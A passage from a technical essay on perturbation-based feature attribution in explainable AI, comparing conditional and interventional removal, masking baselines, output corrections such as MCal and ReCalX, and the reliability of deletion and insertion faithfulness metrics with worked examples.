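Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object that conditional scores give credit to features the model ignores. Their example uses the same f and the same data. The function returns x₁, but at (1, 1) the conditional Shapley value of x₂ is 0.25. They regard this as a causal error, because knowing x₂ tells us what x₁ probably is, but changing x₂ at the model's input does not change the output. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the world, and one finds their effects by interventional removal, which means setting some inputs while the others keep their usual distribution.

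By this reasoning, f and g should receive different scores because they are different functions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores by conditional removal but approximated them by interventional removal, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition, and that attempts to improve the approximation make the scores worse.

They also ran tests with linear models, including one on smartphone motion data, and found that interventional scores were closer to the known contributions. But they defined a feature's contribution as its weight times its distance from its mean, which is exactly what interventional removal computes for a linear model. The tests therefore show that software estimates that quantity well, but give no reason to prefer it to a different one. The causal argument is sound about the function, but it does not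 establish that the function's values at (0, 1) are worth knowing, because gradient descent may have produced them by chance.

Conditional removal can also understate the importance of features that the model uses. In the example, both features score 0 under conditional occlusion, even though f uses only x₁. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) describes the same risk in images: if a generative model can reconstruct the masked region from its surroundings, it restores what the mask removed, and the region appears unimportant. Crude replacements tend instead to make unimportant regions appear important.

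### Which inputs the model will meet

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. In one of their examples, people who have been refused a loan want to know what to change. The researchers trained a linear model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their average values in that order. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This was bound to happen with a linear model, because the interventional score measures the effect of moving a feature to its average. The example is still useful because the bank will run its model on whatever the applicant submits next, including an unusual combination of values.

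The paper's other example is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. It combines real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients with a simulated response that depends on 40 of them. The model is a lasso, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further tests, but it could lead the bank's applicant to change a feature the model doesn't use.

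The same property can help check for bias. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of five-year mortality to survey data from 25,535 people, without including body mass index as an input. Conditional scores still attributed some of the model's output to body mass index, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. This is wrong about which inputs the model uses, but it could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers excluded. Chen and colleagues add that a simple correlation analysis could reveal this too.

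Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, take the stricter position that a score is valid, by definition, only if the data distribution supports it. This rules out LIME and the usual sampled form of SHAP. Their method compares how common a feature's value is among examples that the classifier puts in the predicted class with how common it is among the rest, and it never runs the classifier on an altered input. On the data above, it would score x₁ and x₂ equally under both f and g. They concede that LIME and sampled SHAP have a different aim, understanding the model across its whole input space, but consider that aim of limited practical use.

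That conclusion seems premature, because data change after a model goes into use, and features that once varied together may stop doing so. If a sensor fails and x₂ drops to 0 while x₁ stays at 1, f still outputs 1 but g outputs 6. An engineer would want to know about this difference beforehand, and only interventional scores reveal it. Users may also find these scores easier to read. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a variant of the Shapley value that draws every absent feature independently as the clearest, although it produces even more impossible combinations than ordinary interventional removal.

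The sensor argument is weak for the brain scan with a black square, because hospitals don't produce such scans. A doctor has good reason to prefer a comparison with a plausible scan. But conditional removal requires the distribution of the hidden part given the visible part. We can estimate this by counting when there are ten yes-or-no features, but not when there are thousands of pixels, because no two scans share the same visible part. A second model then has to supply the plausible values, and its errors affect the scores.

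## Repairs that keep the perturbation in the input

Four kinds of repair still mask the input. One draws plausible replacement values from a second model, another trains the network on masked inputs, a third uses a network that can run with parts of the input missing, and the fourth corrects the network's outputs afterwards. Each changes a different part of the calculation and so leaves different faults in the score.

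### Plausible replacement values

Marginalisation, despite its name, is a form of conditional removal, which Zintgraf and colleagues (2017) applied to image classifiers. The score of feature i is

R_i = f(x) − Σ_v p(v | the other features) · f(x with x_i set to v),

where p(v | the other features) is the probability of the value v given everything that stays visible. They estimated this probability from nearby pixels, on the assumption that a pixel depends mainly on its neighbours. If the estimate is good, the altered images look realistic and no single baseline colour decides the score. But each sampled value costs a run of the classifier. With ten samples per position, the 4,356 passes of a sliding patch become 43,560. Nearby pixels are also enough to match the colour around a gap, but not to draw the missing half of a face.

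Chang and colleagues (2018) used inpainting, in which a generative model trained on images fills the gap from the rest of the picture. According to Popescu and colleagues, who reuse the method, it gives every pixel a probability of being dropped. The algorithm draws a mask from these probabilities, fills the dropped pixels, runs the classifier and computes the log-odds of the class, log(p/(1 − p)). It then adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent to find either the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification or the smallest region that is enough for one. The final probabilities serve as importance scores for the pixels.

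A good inpainting model can restore what the mask removed. Suppose a patch hides a dog's eye while the rest of the face stays visible, and the classifier outputs 0.9 for "dog" with the eye and 0.3 without it. An inpainting model trained on many dogs will probably draw another eye. If it does so in nine samples out of ten, the average output is 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.3 = 0.84, and the eye's score is 0.9 − 0.84 = 0.06. If the fill never contained an eye, the score would be 0.6. In general, a model that restores the evidence with probability r shrinks the score to (1 − r) times the full effect, so better inpainting can make a feature look less important.

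Like other conditional scores, the eye's score of 0.06 measures how much the eye added to what the rest of the face already implied, not whether the classifier uses the eye. Popescu and colleagues accept that ignoring redundant features removes many false positives, but worry that it also hides features that are only partly redundant.

### Knockoffs

Popescu and colleagues therefore looked for replacement values that are realistic but resemble the original as little as possible. They used knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015 for selecting variables in statistical models. The knockoffs for an input x are a second set of values x̃ that satisfies two conditions. First, swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of x and x̃ unchanged, so an input with some features replaced follows the same distribution as real data. Second, the knockoffs must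 contain no information about the label beyond what x contains. Building them without using the label ensures this.

To make knockoffs for images of handwritten digits, Popescu and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They set one pixel to 0, passed the image through the autoencoder and kept the rebuilt value for that pixel. They then repeated this for the next pixel, starting from the altered image. Once every pixel had a new value, the knockoff image was complete, and they used its pixels to fill in the masked pixels of the original.

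They wanted replacements that made the image less similar to the original but kept the classifier's probability for the original class high, which they took as a sign that the image was still realistic. Knockoffs from a five-number code gave the best trade-off, while a 16-number code overfitted. But a high probability is an ambiguous sign, because the probability also stays high when the replacement restores the evidence it was meant to remove.

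A knockoff must be realistic, which limits how much it can differ from the original feature. In the earlier dataset, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, an input (x̃₁, x₂) is realistic only if x̃₁ = x₂. The only valid knockoff of x₁ is therefore x₁ itself, and both features score 0, as they do under conditional occlusion. Knockoffs can help only when the visible features don't fully determine the masked one.

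Knockoffs can also add bias. Popescu and colleagues report that their knockoff images tended to look like a typical digit of the same class or like a different digit that complemented the original. A classifier will respond to a stroke from another digit as evidence for that digit. The condition that knockoffs contain no extra information about the label applies to the data, so the network's output can still change when a particular knockoff is used as input.

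### Scores that never query the network on altered inputs

DFAX is Li and Ting's method of comparing how common a feature's value is in different classes. Its score for feature s is

R_s = p_s(x_s | predicted class) − p_s(x_s | all other classes),

where p_s is the density of the feature's value among the examples with those predictions. The method estimates it by kernel density estimation, a smoothed count of how many examples have similar values. There is no masked input, so there is neither a baseline to add bias nor an OOD output to interpret.

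Scoring each feature separately can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier answers "same" when two yes-or-no features agree and "different" when they disagree, and all four combinations are equally common. Each value of each feature then occurs equally often in both classes, so DFAX gives both features a score of 0. Occlusion would detect that changing either feature changes the answer.

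It is also unclear how much DFAX reveals about the classifier. Li and Ting point out that the method can use true labels instead of predictions, in which case it describes the classes in the data without any classifier. Their digit classifier was 99% accurate, so its predictions should produce nearly the same scores as the true labels. A second classifier with equal accuracy would get much the same explanation even if it relied on different pixels.

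Li and Ting compared DFAX with five other methods on ten datasets, using 100 test examples from each. One measure was deletion AUC, the classifier's average confidence as they masked the top-ranked features one after another, so lower is better. DFAX scored 0.324, the next-best method 0.460 and a random ranking 0.571. In a separate test on breast tumour samples, they kept the 157 top-ranked of each cell's 314 genes and gave the others random values. The classifier's label stayed the same for 95.6% of cells with DFAX's ranking and 79.5% with the ranking from DLIME, a variant of LIME fitted to real data points.

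These tests run the classifier on inputs with random values, although Li and Ting reject explanations based on such inputs. They reply that their definition restricts how one builds an explanation, not how one tests it. But if the classifier's outputs on those inputs are irrelevant to its normal behaviour, those outputs are weak evidence about which explanation is better. The results do show that ranking features by how typical they are of the predicted class works well for finding the ones whose removal changes the output.

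### Training on masked inputs

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, trained the network on masked inputs. Their method, feature perturbation augmentation, alters half the training batches. For ImageNet photographs, it draws a masking rate between 0 and 30% for each altered batch and sets that share of pixels to 0. It also blanks a square up to ten pixels wide surrounding one in every hundred of the chosen pixels. The network learns to classify both altered and unaltered images, and it needs to be trained only once, however many attribution methods are tested later.

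The training lowered accuracy on unmasked images slightly, from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101 (photographs of dishes).

Brocki and Chung designed the method for testing attributions, and it had a large effect on the test results. They masked pixels from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates important pixels from unimportant ones. On Food101, integrated gradients scored 11.6 on the ordinary network when they kept the signs of the attributions and 22.6 when they ignored them. After training on masked images, it scored 67.7 with the signs and 29.4 without. Masking pixels with negative attributions then raised the output, as it should if those pixels were evidence against the class, whereas on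 the ordinary network it had lowered the output from the start.

Brocki and Chung suggest that the unfamiliar masks had been disturbing the ordinary network and hiding this effect. That is plausible, but they computed attributions separately for each network, so the second network may also have been easier to explain. We can't tell from their results how much of the difference comes from a more reliable test and how much from a more explainable model.

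The models f = x₁ and g = 6·x₁ − 5·x₂, which agree wherever x₁ = x₂, illustrate the objection that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose we train either one further by gradient descent on the squared error, setting each feature to 0 half the time and keeping the original label. The example (1, 1) then appears equally often as (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), always with the target 1. Setting the derivatives of the error to zero gives 2·w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 2·w₂ = 2, so both weights end at 2/3 from either starting model.

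| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f before retraining | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| g before retraining | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Either after retraining | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The retrained scores no longer depend on the initial weights, which removes the fault Hase and colleagues objected to. But they explain neither f, which ignores feature 2, nor g. The output on the unmasked example has also changed, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that a network still relies on the same features.

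Retraining also doesn't resolve the baseline's ambiguity, because the network still cannot distinguish a masked pixel from one whose real value is 0. Retraining prepares the network only for the kinds of masks used in training, so a network retrained on inputs masked with zeros may still handle blurred patches badly.

### Networks that can leave parts out

A vision transformer can avoid the replacement value, as in the ImageNet experiments of Jain and colleagues. The transformer converts each square of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. In each attention layer, every token's new value includes a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights that sum to 1. One can therefore delete a square's token before the first layer and run the network as usual on the remaining tokens. An attention mask has the same effect without deleting tokens, because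 it sets the weights on unwanted tokens to 0.

Deletion removes the colour and outline of the mask, but the remaining attention weights must sum to 1. If half of a token's attention weight is on squares showing a tumour and half is on normal tissue, deleting the normal tissue doubles the weight on the tumour. Deleting irrelevant squares can therefore change the output. A list with half its tokens missing is also OOD if every training image was complete.

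Sridhar and colleagues tested architectural support of this kind on medical data, with mixed results. On brain scans, missingness bias was higher with attention masks (0.140) than with black squares (0.118). On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, attention masks reduced the bias of the language model Llama 3.1 from 0.161 to 0.027. On a breast cancer dataset, using the built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, roughly doubled the bias from 0.102 to 0.213.

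The XGBoost result probably occurs because XGBoost sends a missing value down a default branch at each split. If the training data had no missing values, those default branches were not learned from data. An architecture that accepts missing features therefore needs no replacement values, but the model may still need training examples with features missing.

Such a repair may also be unavailable for a given network. Researchers have modified convolutional networks to suppress the influence of masked regions, but each modification is specific to an architecture and requires access to the network's internals.

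### MCal

MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues propose, leaves the input and the network alone and corrects the network's logits, the raw class scores that it turns into probabilities. For a masked input x′, the network produces a list of logits z = f(x′), one for each of m classes. MCal replaces them with

R(z) = W·z + b,

where W is a matrix of m × m numbers and b is a list of m numbers. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift. Brain scans with four classes need only 4² + 4 = 20 parameters.

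To fit W and b, one runs the network on each training input twice, unmasked and with random features masked. The target is the class c that the network itself predicts on the unmasked input, whether or not that prediction is correct. The loss is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the corrected output gives to c. With u = W·z + b, this is

loss = log Σ_k exp(u_k) − u_c.

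The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function of u, and subtracting the linear term u_c keeps it convex. Because the network's weights are frozen, z is a fixed list of numbers, so u changes linearly with W and b. The loss and its average over the training examples are therefore convex in W and b, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Retraining the network doesn't have this guarantee, because its outputs depend nonlinearly on its weights.

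Convexity does not make the solution unique. For example, adding the same number to every entry of b changes no probability. Convexity also does not prevent overfitting when there are more parameters than examples. In that case, Sridhar and colleagues recommend penalising large parameters or allowing only the diagonal of W to be nonzero.

Suppose a two-class model gives a clean scan logits of (2, 0) for "tumor" and "healthy", and blacking out normal tissue lowers the "tumor" logit by 3. The probability of "tumor" falls from 0.88 to 0.27, so occlusion gives the normal tissue a score of 0.61. If masks at this rate also lower the "tumor" logit by 3 on other scans, a correction with b = (3, 0) and W left as the identity restores the original output, and the tissue's score becomes 0.

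When a mask hides the tumour, the target is still "tumor", but the logits may be the same as those of a masked healthy scan. If they are, no function of the logits can distinguish the two scans, and the loss is lowest when the corrected probability equals the share of such cases that the network called "tumor" before masking. A fully masked input gives the same logits for every scan, so minimising the loss makes the corrected output match how often the network predicts each class on unmasked scans. MCal thus replaces the arbitrary class that a network assigns to a blank image with these frequencies, which are a sensible output when the input contains no information.

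The shift usually depends on how much of the input is masked, so Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate map for each masking rate, such as 1/16 to 15/16 in steps of 1/16 for images. When LIME or SHAP queries the model on a masked input, MCal applies the map with the closest rate. Fitting took at most five seconds in their timed runs.

### How well the correction works

They tested MCal with a vision transformer on three sets of medical images, Llama 3.1 on two sets of exam questions and XGBoost on three tables of patient data. The masks were black squares for images, a placeholder string for words and the mean value for table entries. The retrained models learned from inputs with each feature masked half the time. The values below are missingness bias, so lower is better:

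| Data | Unmodified model | Retrained model | Architectural support | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue (BreakHis) | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| Intensive care (PhysioNet) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
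| Breast cancer | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring (CTG) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining did better on the eighth, brain scans. Changing the baseline was less reliable. Using the mean colour instead of black lowered the bias on chest X-rays from 0.170 to 0.097 but raised it on breast tissue from 0.187 to 0.420.

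Surprisingly, a map with so few parameters can do better than retraining the whole network. Sridhar and colleagues suspect this is because MCal used a separate map for each masking rate, while the retrained network had to handle every rate with one set of weights. A single MCal map for all rates typically did worse than retraining. With longer training on the tabular data, either method could do better, so we can't conclude from the table that correcting the outputs is better in general.

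The measure also favours MCal, which learns to reproduce the clean predictions and so should match their class frequencies. A better test is whether the explanations improve. On the brain scans, the squares that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on their own preserved more of the model's confidence after the correction. But the corrected model also produced those confidence values, and a model that reacts less to masks would do better on this test even if the ranking stayed the same.

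Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the outputs rather than a deep fault in the network. Their results support this for medical data, but they did not test ImageNet, where a full matrix for 1,000 classes would need 1,001,000 parameters. If black squares make a network classify a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, the logits may no longer contain enough information for any affine map to recover "flatworm".

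MCal can work with commercial models if the company releases their logits, which many don't. In a demonstration on one exam question, it increased the weight of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) in GPT-4o-mini's explanation. Hematuria is a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs in the answer options. Sridhar and colleagues chose this example themselves and note that medical experts still need to check it.

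### Calibrated confidence

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) also corrects outputs, but does so to improve calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Occlusion subtracts one probability from another, and the difference is hard to interpret if masking makes the probabilities unreliable.

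They analyse how well a set S of visible features predicts the label Y. Let f_S be the model's output when only S is visible, and f_∅ its output when everything is masked. The value of S is the amount by which showing it lowers the average cross-entropy with the true label. They prove that

value of S = D_KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S, Y) − CE(f_S).

D_KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅) is the KL divergence between the true class frequencies and the output on the fully masked input. I(f_S, Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the label. CE(f_S) is the calibration error, the average KL divergence between the true class frequencies for a given output and that output. Only the mutual information measures what an explanation should attribute to the features.

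Suppose half of all scans show a tumour, but the model assigns "healthy" a probability of 90% when everything is masked. The KL divergence between the label frequencies and the model's output is 0.51. If showing a border region moves the output to 50% for every scan, the region reveals nothing about the label and the calibration error is 0. The region is still given a value of 0.51, because showing it undid some of the error that masking had caused.

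Decker and colleagues also derive a bound on how far miscalibration can distort the explanation of a single prediction, but it is too loose to be useful at ordinary confidence levels. At 95% confidence, the bound on the mean squared difference between the actual and ideal scores is at least 4.9. Shapley values computed from probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference can never exceed 4 anyway. The evidence for their correction in single explanations is therefore experimental.

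The correction, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. ReCalX sorts masked inputs into bins by the share of features masked and fits one temperature per bin by minimising the cross-entropy with the true labels. In the paper's experiments, 200 validation examples with ten masked versions each were enough to fit the temperature for a bin.

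Ordinary temperature scaling, which fits one temperature on unmasked data, was less reliable. The table shows the largest calibration error at any masking level for four ImageNet classifiers with masked pixels set to 0:

| Classifier | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
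| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

The error usually grew with the masking level, but for ResNet50 it was worst when little of the image was masked. The ResNet50 result matters for occlusion, which masks one small patch at a time. On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the largest error by 6.9% to 92.3%, depending on the model and dataset.

Explanations also became more stable. When Decker and colleagues made tiny changes to the images, the average change in ResNet50's occlusion scores fell from 0.965 to 0.825, and LIME and sampled Shapley values also improved. Stability alone is weak evidence, since a method that gave every image the same scores would be perfectly stable. On a dataset of electricity prices, they retrained the model without the three top-ranked features. The loss rose by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking, so the corrected ranking was better at identifying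 features that help predict the label.

ReCalX has a limited effect on occlusion itself, because all single-patch masks of the same size fall into the same bin and share a temperature. With two classes, dividing the logits by a shared temperature cannot change the order of the masked inputs' probabilities, so the patches keep their ranking. ReCalX can still change the size of their scores. It can also change the rankings from LIME and Shapley values, which combine inputs masked to different degrees.

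Decker and colleagues chose temperatures partly because they never change the order of the classes. They warn that arbitrary changes to the outputs could distort the behaviour one wants to explain. But this restriction also prevents ReCalX from correcting the prediction for the brain scan that becomes "healthy" when black squares cover normal tissue. Raising the temperature can bring the probability of "healthy" down towards 50%, but "healthy" remains the more likely class. This is also why temperature scaling left the bias on the breast cancer data at 0.102 in Sridhar and colleagues' results.

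MCal can restore the "tumor" label because its matrix can reorder the classes, but the scores then describe the network together with the correction. Both methods also apply the same correction to all masks of roughly the same size. If covering a bright region disturbs the network more than covering a dark one, the correction fits neither exactly, and part of the difference between the two regions' scores still comes from the black squares.

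## What deletion, insertion and average drop measure

Attribution maps can't be checked against a known correct answer, because nobody knows beforehand which pixels a network relied on. Researchers therefore test a map's faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model computes, by masking the features the map ranks highest and measuring how the output changes. Li and Ting's deletion results come from such a test. Because these tests run the network on masked inputs, they have the same two faults as occlusion. The baseline can add information, and the output may be an arbitrary response to an out-of-distribution input.

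### Three scores from masked inputs

To compute deletion AUC, one masks the features in order of rank, highest first, and averages the network's output over the steps. To compute insertion AUC, one starts from a fully masked input and restores the features in the same order. With d features,

deletion AUC = (1/d) · Σ_k f(x with the top k features masked)

insertion AUC = (1/d) · Σ_k f(x with all but the top k features masked),

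where k runs from 1 to d. If the map has found the important features, the output should fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion, so a low deletion AUC and a high insertion AUC count as good.

Average drop uses a single point on the deletion curve. One masks a fixed share of top-ranked features in each of N inputs and averages the relative fall in confidence:

average drop = (1/N) · Σ_n [f(x_n) − f(x_n with its top share masked)] / f(x_n).

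If masking the top-ranked tenth of the pixels lowers one image's probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and another's from 0.5 to 0.4, the relative falls are 0.67 and 0.20, and the average drop is their mean, 0.43. A larger drop is better in this test. Some papers use the same name for a test that masks everything except the top-ranked features, where a smaller drop is better.

The example network, with input (1, 0.5, 0) and output 0.9, has already produced three different rankings. Occlusion with baseline 0 ranks the features 1, 2, 3, integrated gradients ranks them 1, 3, 2, and occlusion with baseline 1 ranks them 3, 2, 1. Their scores are:

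| Baseline of the test | Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion AUC | Outputs during insertion | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | −0.1, 0, 0 | −0.03 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1, 3, 2 | −0.1, −0.1, 0 | −0.07 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.57 | 0, −0.1, 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 | 0.33 | −0.7, −0.6, 0.9 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.9, −0.6, −0.7 | −0.13 | −0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.33 |
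| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | −0.6, −0.7, −0.7 | −0.67 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.87 |

The ranking 3, 2, 1 is the worst of the three on both metrics when the test masks with 0 and the best on both when it masks with 1. Each occlusion ranking scores better than the other when the test uses the baseline that produced that ranking.

The two metrics can also disagree under one baseline. With baseline 0, integrated gradients has the best deletion AUC and occlusion has the best insertion AUC, because they rank feature 2 differently. Both rank feature 1 first, so it is already absent when deletion removes feature 2 and already present when insertion restores feature 2. Feature 2 lowers the output without feature 1 and raises it with feature 1. Average drop with one feature masked cannot distinguish the two rankings, since it masks feature 1 for both.

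The out-of-distribution (OOD) problem also affects these metrics. If the two features are always equal in the data, the models f = x₁ and g = 6·x₁ − 5·x₂ agree on the data but differ when only one feature is masked. At (1, 1) with baseline 0, ranking feature 1 above feature 2 improves the deletion AUC by 0.5 under f and by 5.5 under g.

There may also be no ranking that correctly shows which features matter. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that the order with the highest insertion AUC gives the best set of features at every size if each best set contains the best set that is one feature smaller. Suppose feature A alone gives an output of 0.6, B and C together give 0.9, and every other single feature or pair gives less than 0.6. The best single feature is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is right at both sizes.

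### Rankings that change with the baseline

Researchers conventionally mask with zeros for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion, as Møller and colleagues do, so a table with both scores often compares results from two baselines. Some researchers still use zeros for both masking orders. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), a paper on vision transformers, sets 196 image patches to zero one at a time and subtracts the area for masking the most important patches first from the area for masking the least important first. On ImageNet, its method, BiCAM, had the largest difference, 0.382 against 0.369 for a rival called AGCAM. But AGCAM had the lower area when the most important patches were masked first, 0.161 against 0.165.

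How far the baseline alone can change the outcome is the subject of a large comparison by Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*. They computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet validation images, and repeated the test with different baselines. The full set had 11:

| Kind of baseline | Versions |
|---|---|
| Constant colour | zero, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median, a random colour |
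| Noise | uniform, normal |
| Taken from the image itself | its mean colour, its pixels shuffled across the image, its pixels shuffled locally |
| Altered frequencies | shuffled magnitudes, shuffled phases |

The ranking of the methods under deletion changed so much with the baseline that one could choose a baseline to favour a particular method. Insertion gave a much steadier ranking over 14,000 explanations. On a vision transformer, with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations, deletion was just as unstable and insertion was somewhat less steady than before.

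Insertion's steadiness is less reassuring because most of its score comes from unrealistic images. Picard and colleagues measured how far each masked image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. By this measure, an average of 80% of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of baseline, whereas deletion starts with the original photograph.

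Picard and colleagues infer that insertion mostly measures how quickly a method's top pixels make the image recognisable to the network again. That would explain why the ranking hardly depends on the test's starting baseline. If they are right, the rankings agree across baselines because all the baselines share a fault, so this agreement is not evidence that the ranking is correct.

Combining deletion and insertion into one score does little to reduce the dependence on the baseline. Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting deletion from insertion for this purpose, but when Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 attribution methods and ten baselines, the ranking of the methods still changed with the baseline. They suspect that the earlier result was more stable because it came from testing only baselines that remove little information.

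### The same problem in a linear model

Picard and colleagues also trace the instability to a model with no hidden layers, f(x) = Σ w_i·x_i + c. Saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) both give each feature its weight w_i. Gradient times input, occlusion with baseline 0 and integrated gradients with baseline 0 all give w_i·x_i. (The paper mistakenly prints half this value for integrated gradients, which does not affect the ranking.) RISE, with each feature visible half the time, gives c + ½·(Σ_j w_j·x_j + w_i·x_i), which ranks the features in the same order as w_i·x_i.

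Suppose the deletion test masks with zeros. Masking feature i lowers the output by w_i·x_i, and the output stays lower at every later step. The feature that goes first therefore counts d times, the next one d − 1 times, and the last one once. If u₁ is the top-ranked feature, u₂ the next and so on,

d · deletion AUC = d·f(x) − [d·w_u₁·x_u₁ + (d − 1)·w_u₂·x_u₂ + … + 1·w_u_d·x_u_d].

By the rearrangement inequality, the sum in brackets is largest when the largest products have the largest multipliers. Ranking the features by w_i·x_i, from largest to smallest, therefore gives the best possible deletion AUC. Occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and RISE all produce this ranking.

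Suppose instead that the test perturbs a feature by adding random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which averages ½. On average this changes the output by ½·w_i, whatever the feature's value. The best order now depends only on the weights, and Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal.

Their conclusion has the wrong sign. Adding a positive number to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the deletion AUC is lowest when the smallest weights come first, which is saliency's order reversed. Saliency's own order is optimal if the test subtracts the noise. A model with weights (3, 1) and input (0.2, 0.9) has output 1.5 and shows all three cases:

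| What the test does to a feature | Mean output, saliency's order (1, 2) | Mean output, occlusion's order (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 0.45 | **0.30** |
| Adds noise averaging ½ | 3.25 | **2.75** |
| Subtracts noise averaging ½ | **−0.25** | 0.25 |

In the middle row, occlusion's order scores best only because, with two features, it happens to be the reverse of saliency's. The paper's main point still holds after the correction, because the best order depends on the input's values when the test masks with zeros but not when it adds or subtracts noise. Picard and colleagues prove that, for each kind of perturbation, insertion and deletion have the same optimal methods, and the same reversal applies to that result.

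The derivation extends to any fixed baseline b. Masking feature i then lowers the output by w_i·(x_i − b), which is its occlusion score with that baseline. So on a linear model, occlusion always achieves the best possible deletion AUC when the test uses the same baseline, but it may do worse than another method when the test uses a different one. Comparing occlusion with other methods by deletion AUC therefore partly measures whether occlusion and the test use the same baseline.

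### Removing information or staying realistic

Picard and colleagues require a baseline to remove the information in the masked region and keep the masked image close to the training distribution. They measured removal by how far the network's logits fell as the baseline replaced more of the image. The fixed baselines that removed more information also pushed the image further out of distribution, and none did well on both criteria.

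Filling the deleted area by inpainting can restore the evidence that the deletion test is meant to remove, as with the dog's eye earlier. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow highest, so the deletion test removes it first, and the inpainting model paints in more snow. When the test then masks the dog, the inpainting model may fill that area with snow too, which increases the evidence for "husky". In another of their examples, one map highlighted random pixels and the other highlighted coherent regions, but the inpainted pictures had nearly the same content and the two maps got the same deletion score.

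They conclude that a baseline should not depend on the image but should depend on the network, because what looks empty to a person may not be empty to the network. To build one, they search for an image that produces no activity in the penultimate layer, so that the last layer has nothing to work with except its own constants. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude and a phase (its position). They fix the magnitudes r at the average for the dataset and adjust only the phases φ, to minimise

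‖h(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²,

where h gives the activations of the penultimate layer and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. Fixing the magnitudes keeps the result somewhat like a natural image. The images they obtained differed greatly from one network to another.

This baseline gave a better trade-off than the fixed ones. Some of that advantage is built in, because an image chosen to suppress activation in the penultimate layer should also produce low logits. The search also optimizes the complete baseline image, whereas a deletion test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, and those pieces may not suppress activation when real pixels surround them. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss the best solution because the problem is not convex.

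### High insertion scores from the wrong computation

Even with a good baseline, the network might reach its output on the masked image in a different way than on the original. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan use the term "pathway rerouting" for cases where the network recovers its original prediction on a masked image through hidden features that played no part in that prediction on the original image. They looked for rerouting by producing maps designed purely to score well.

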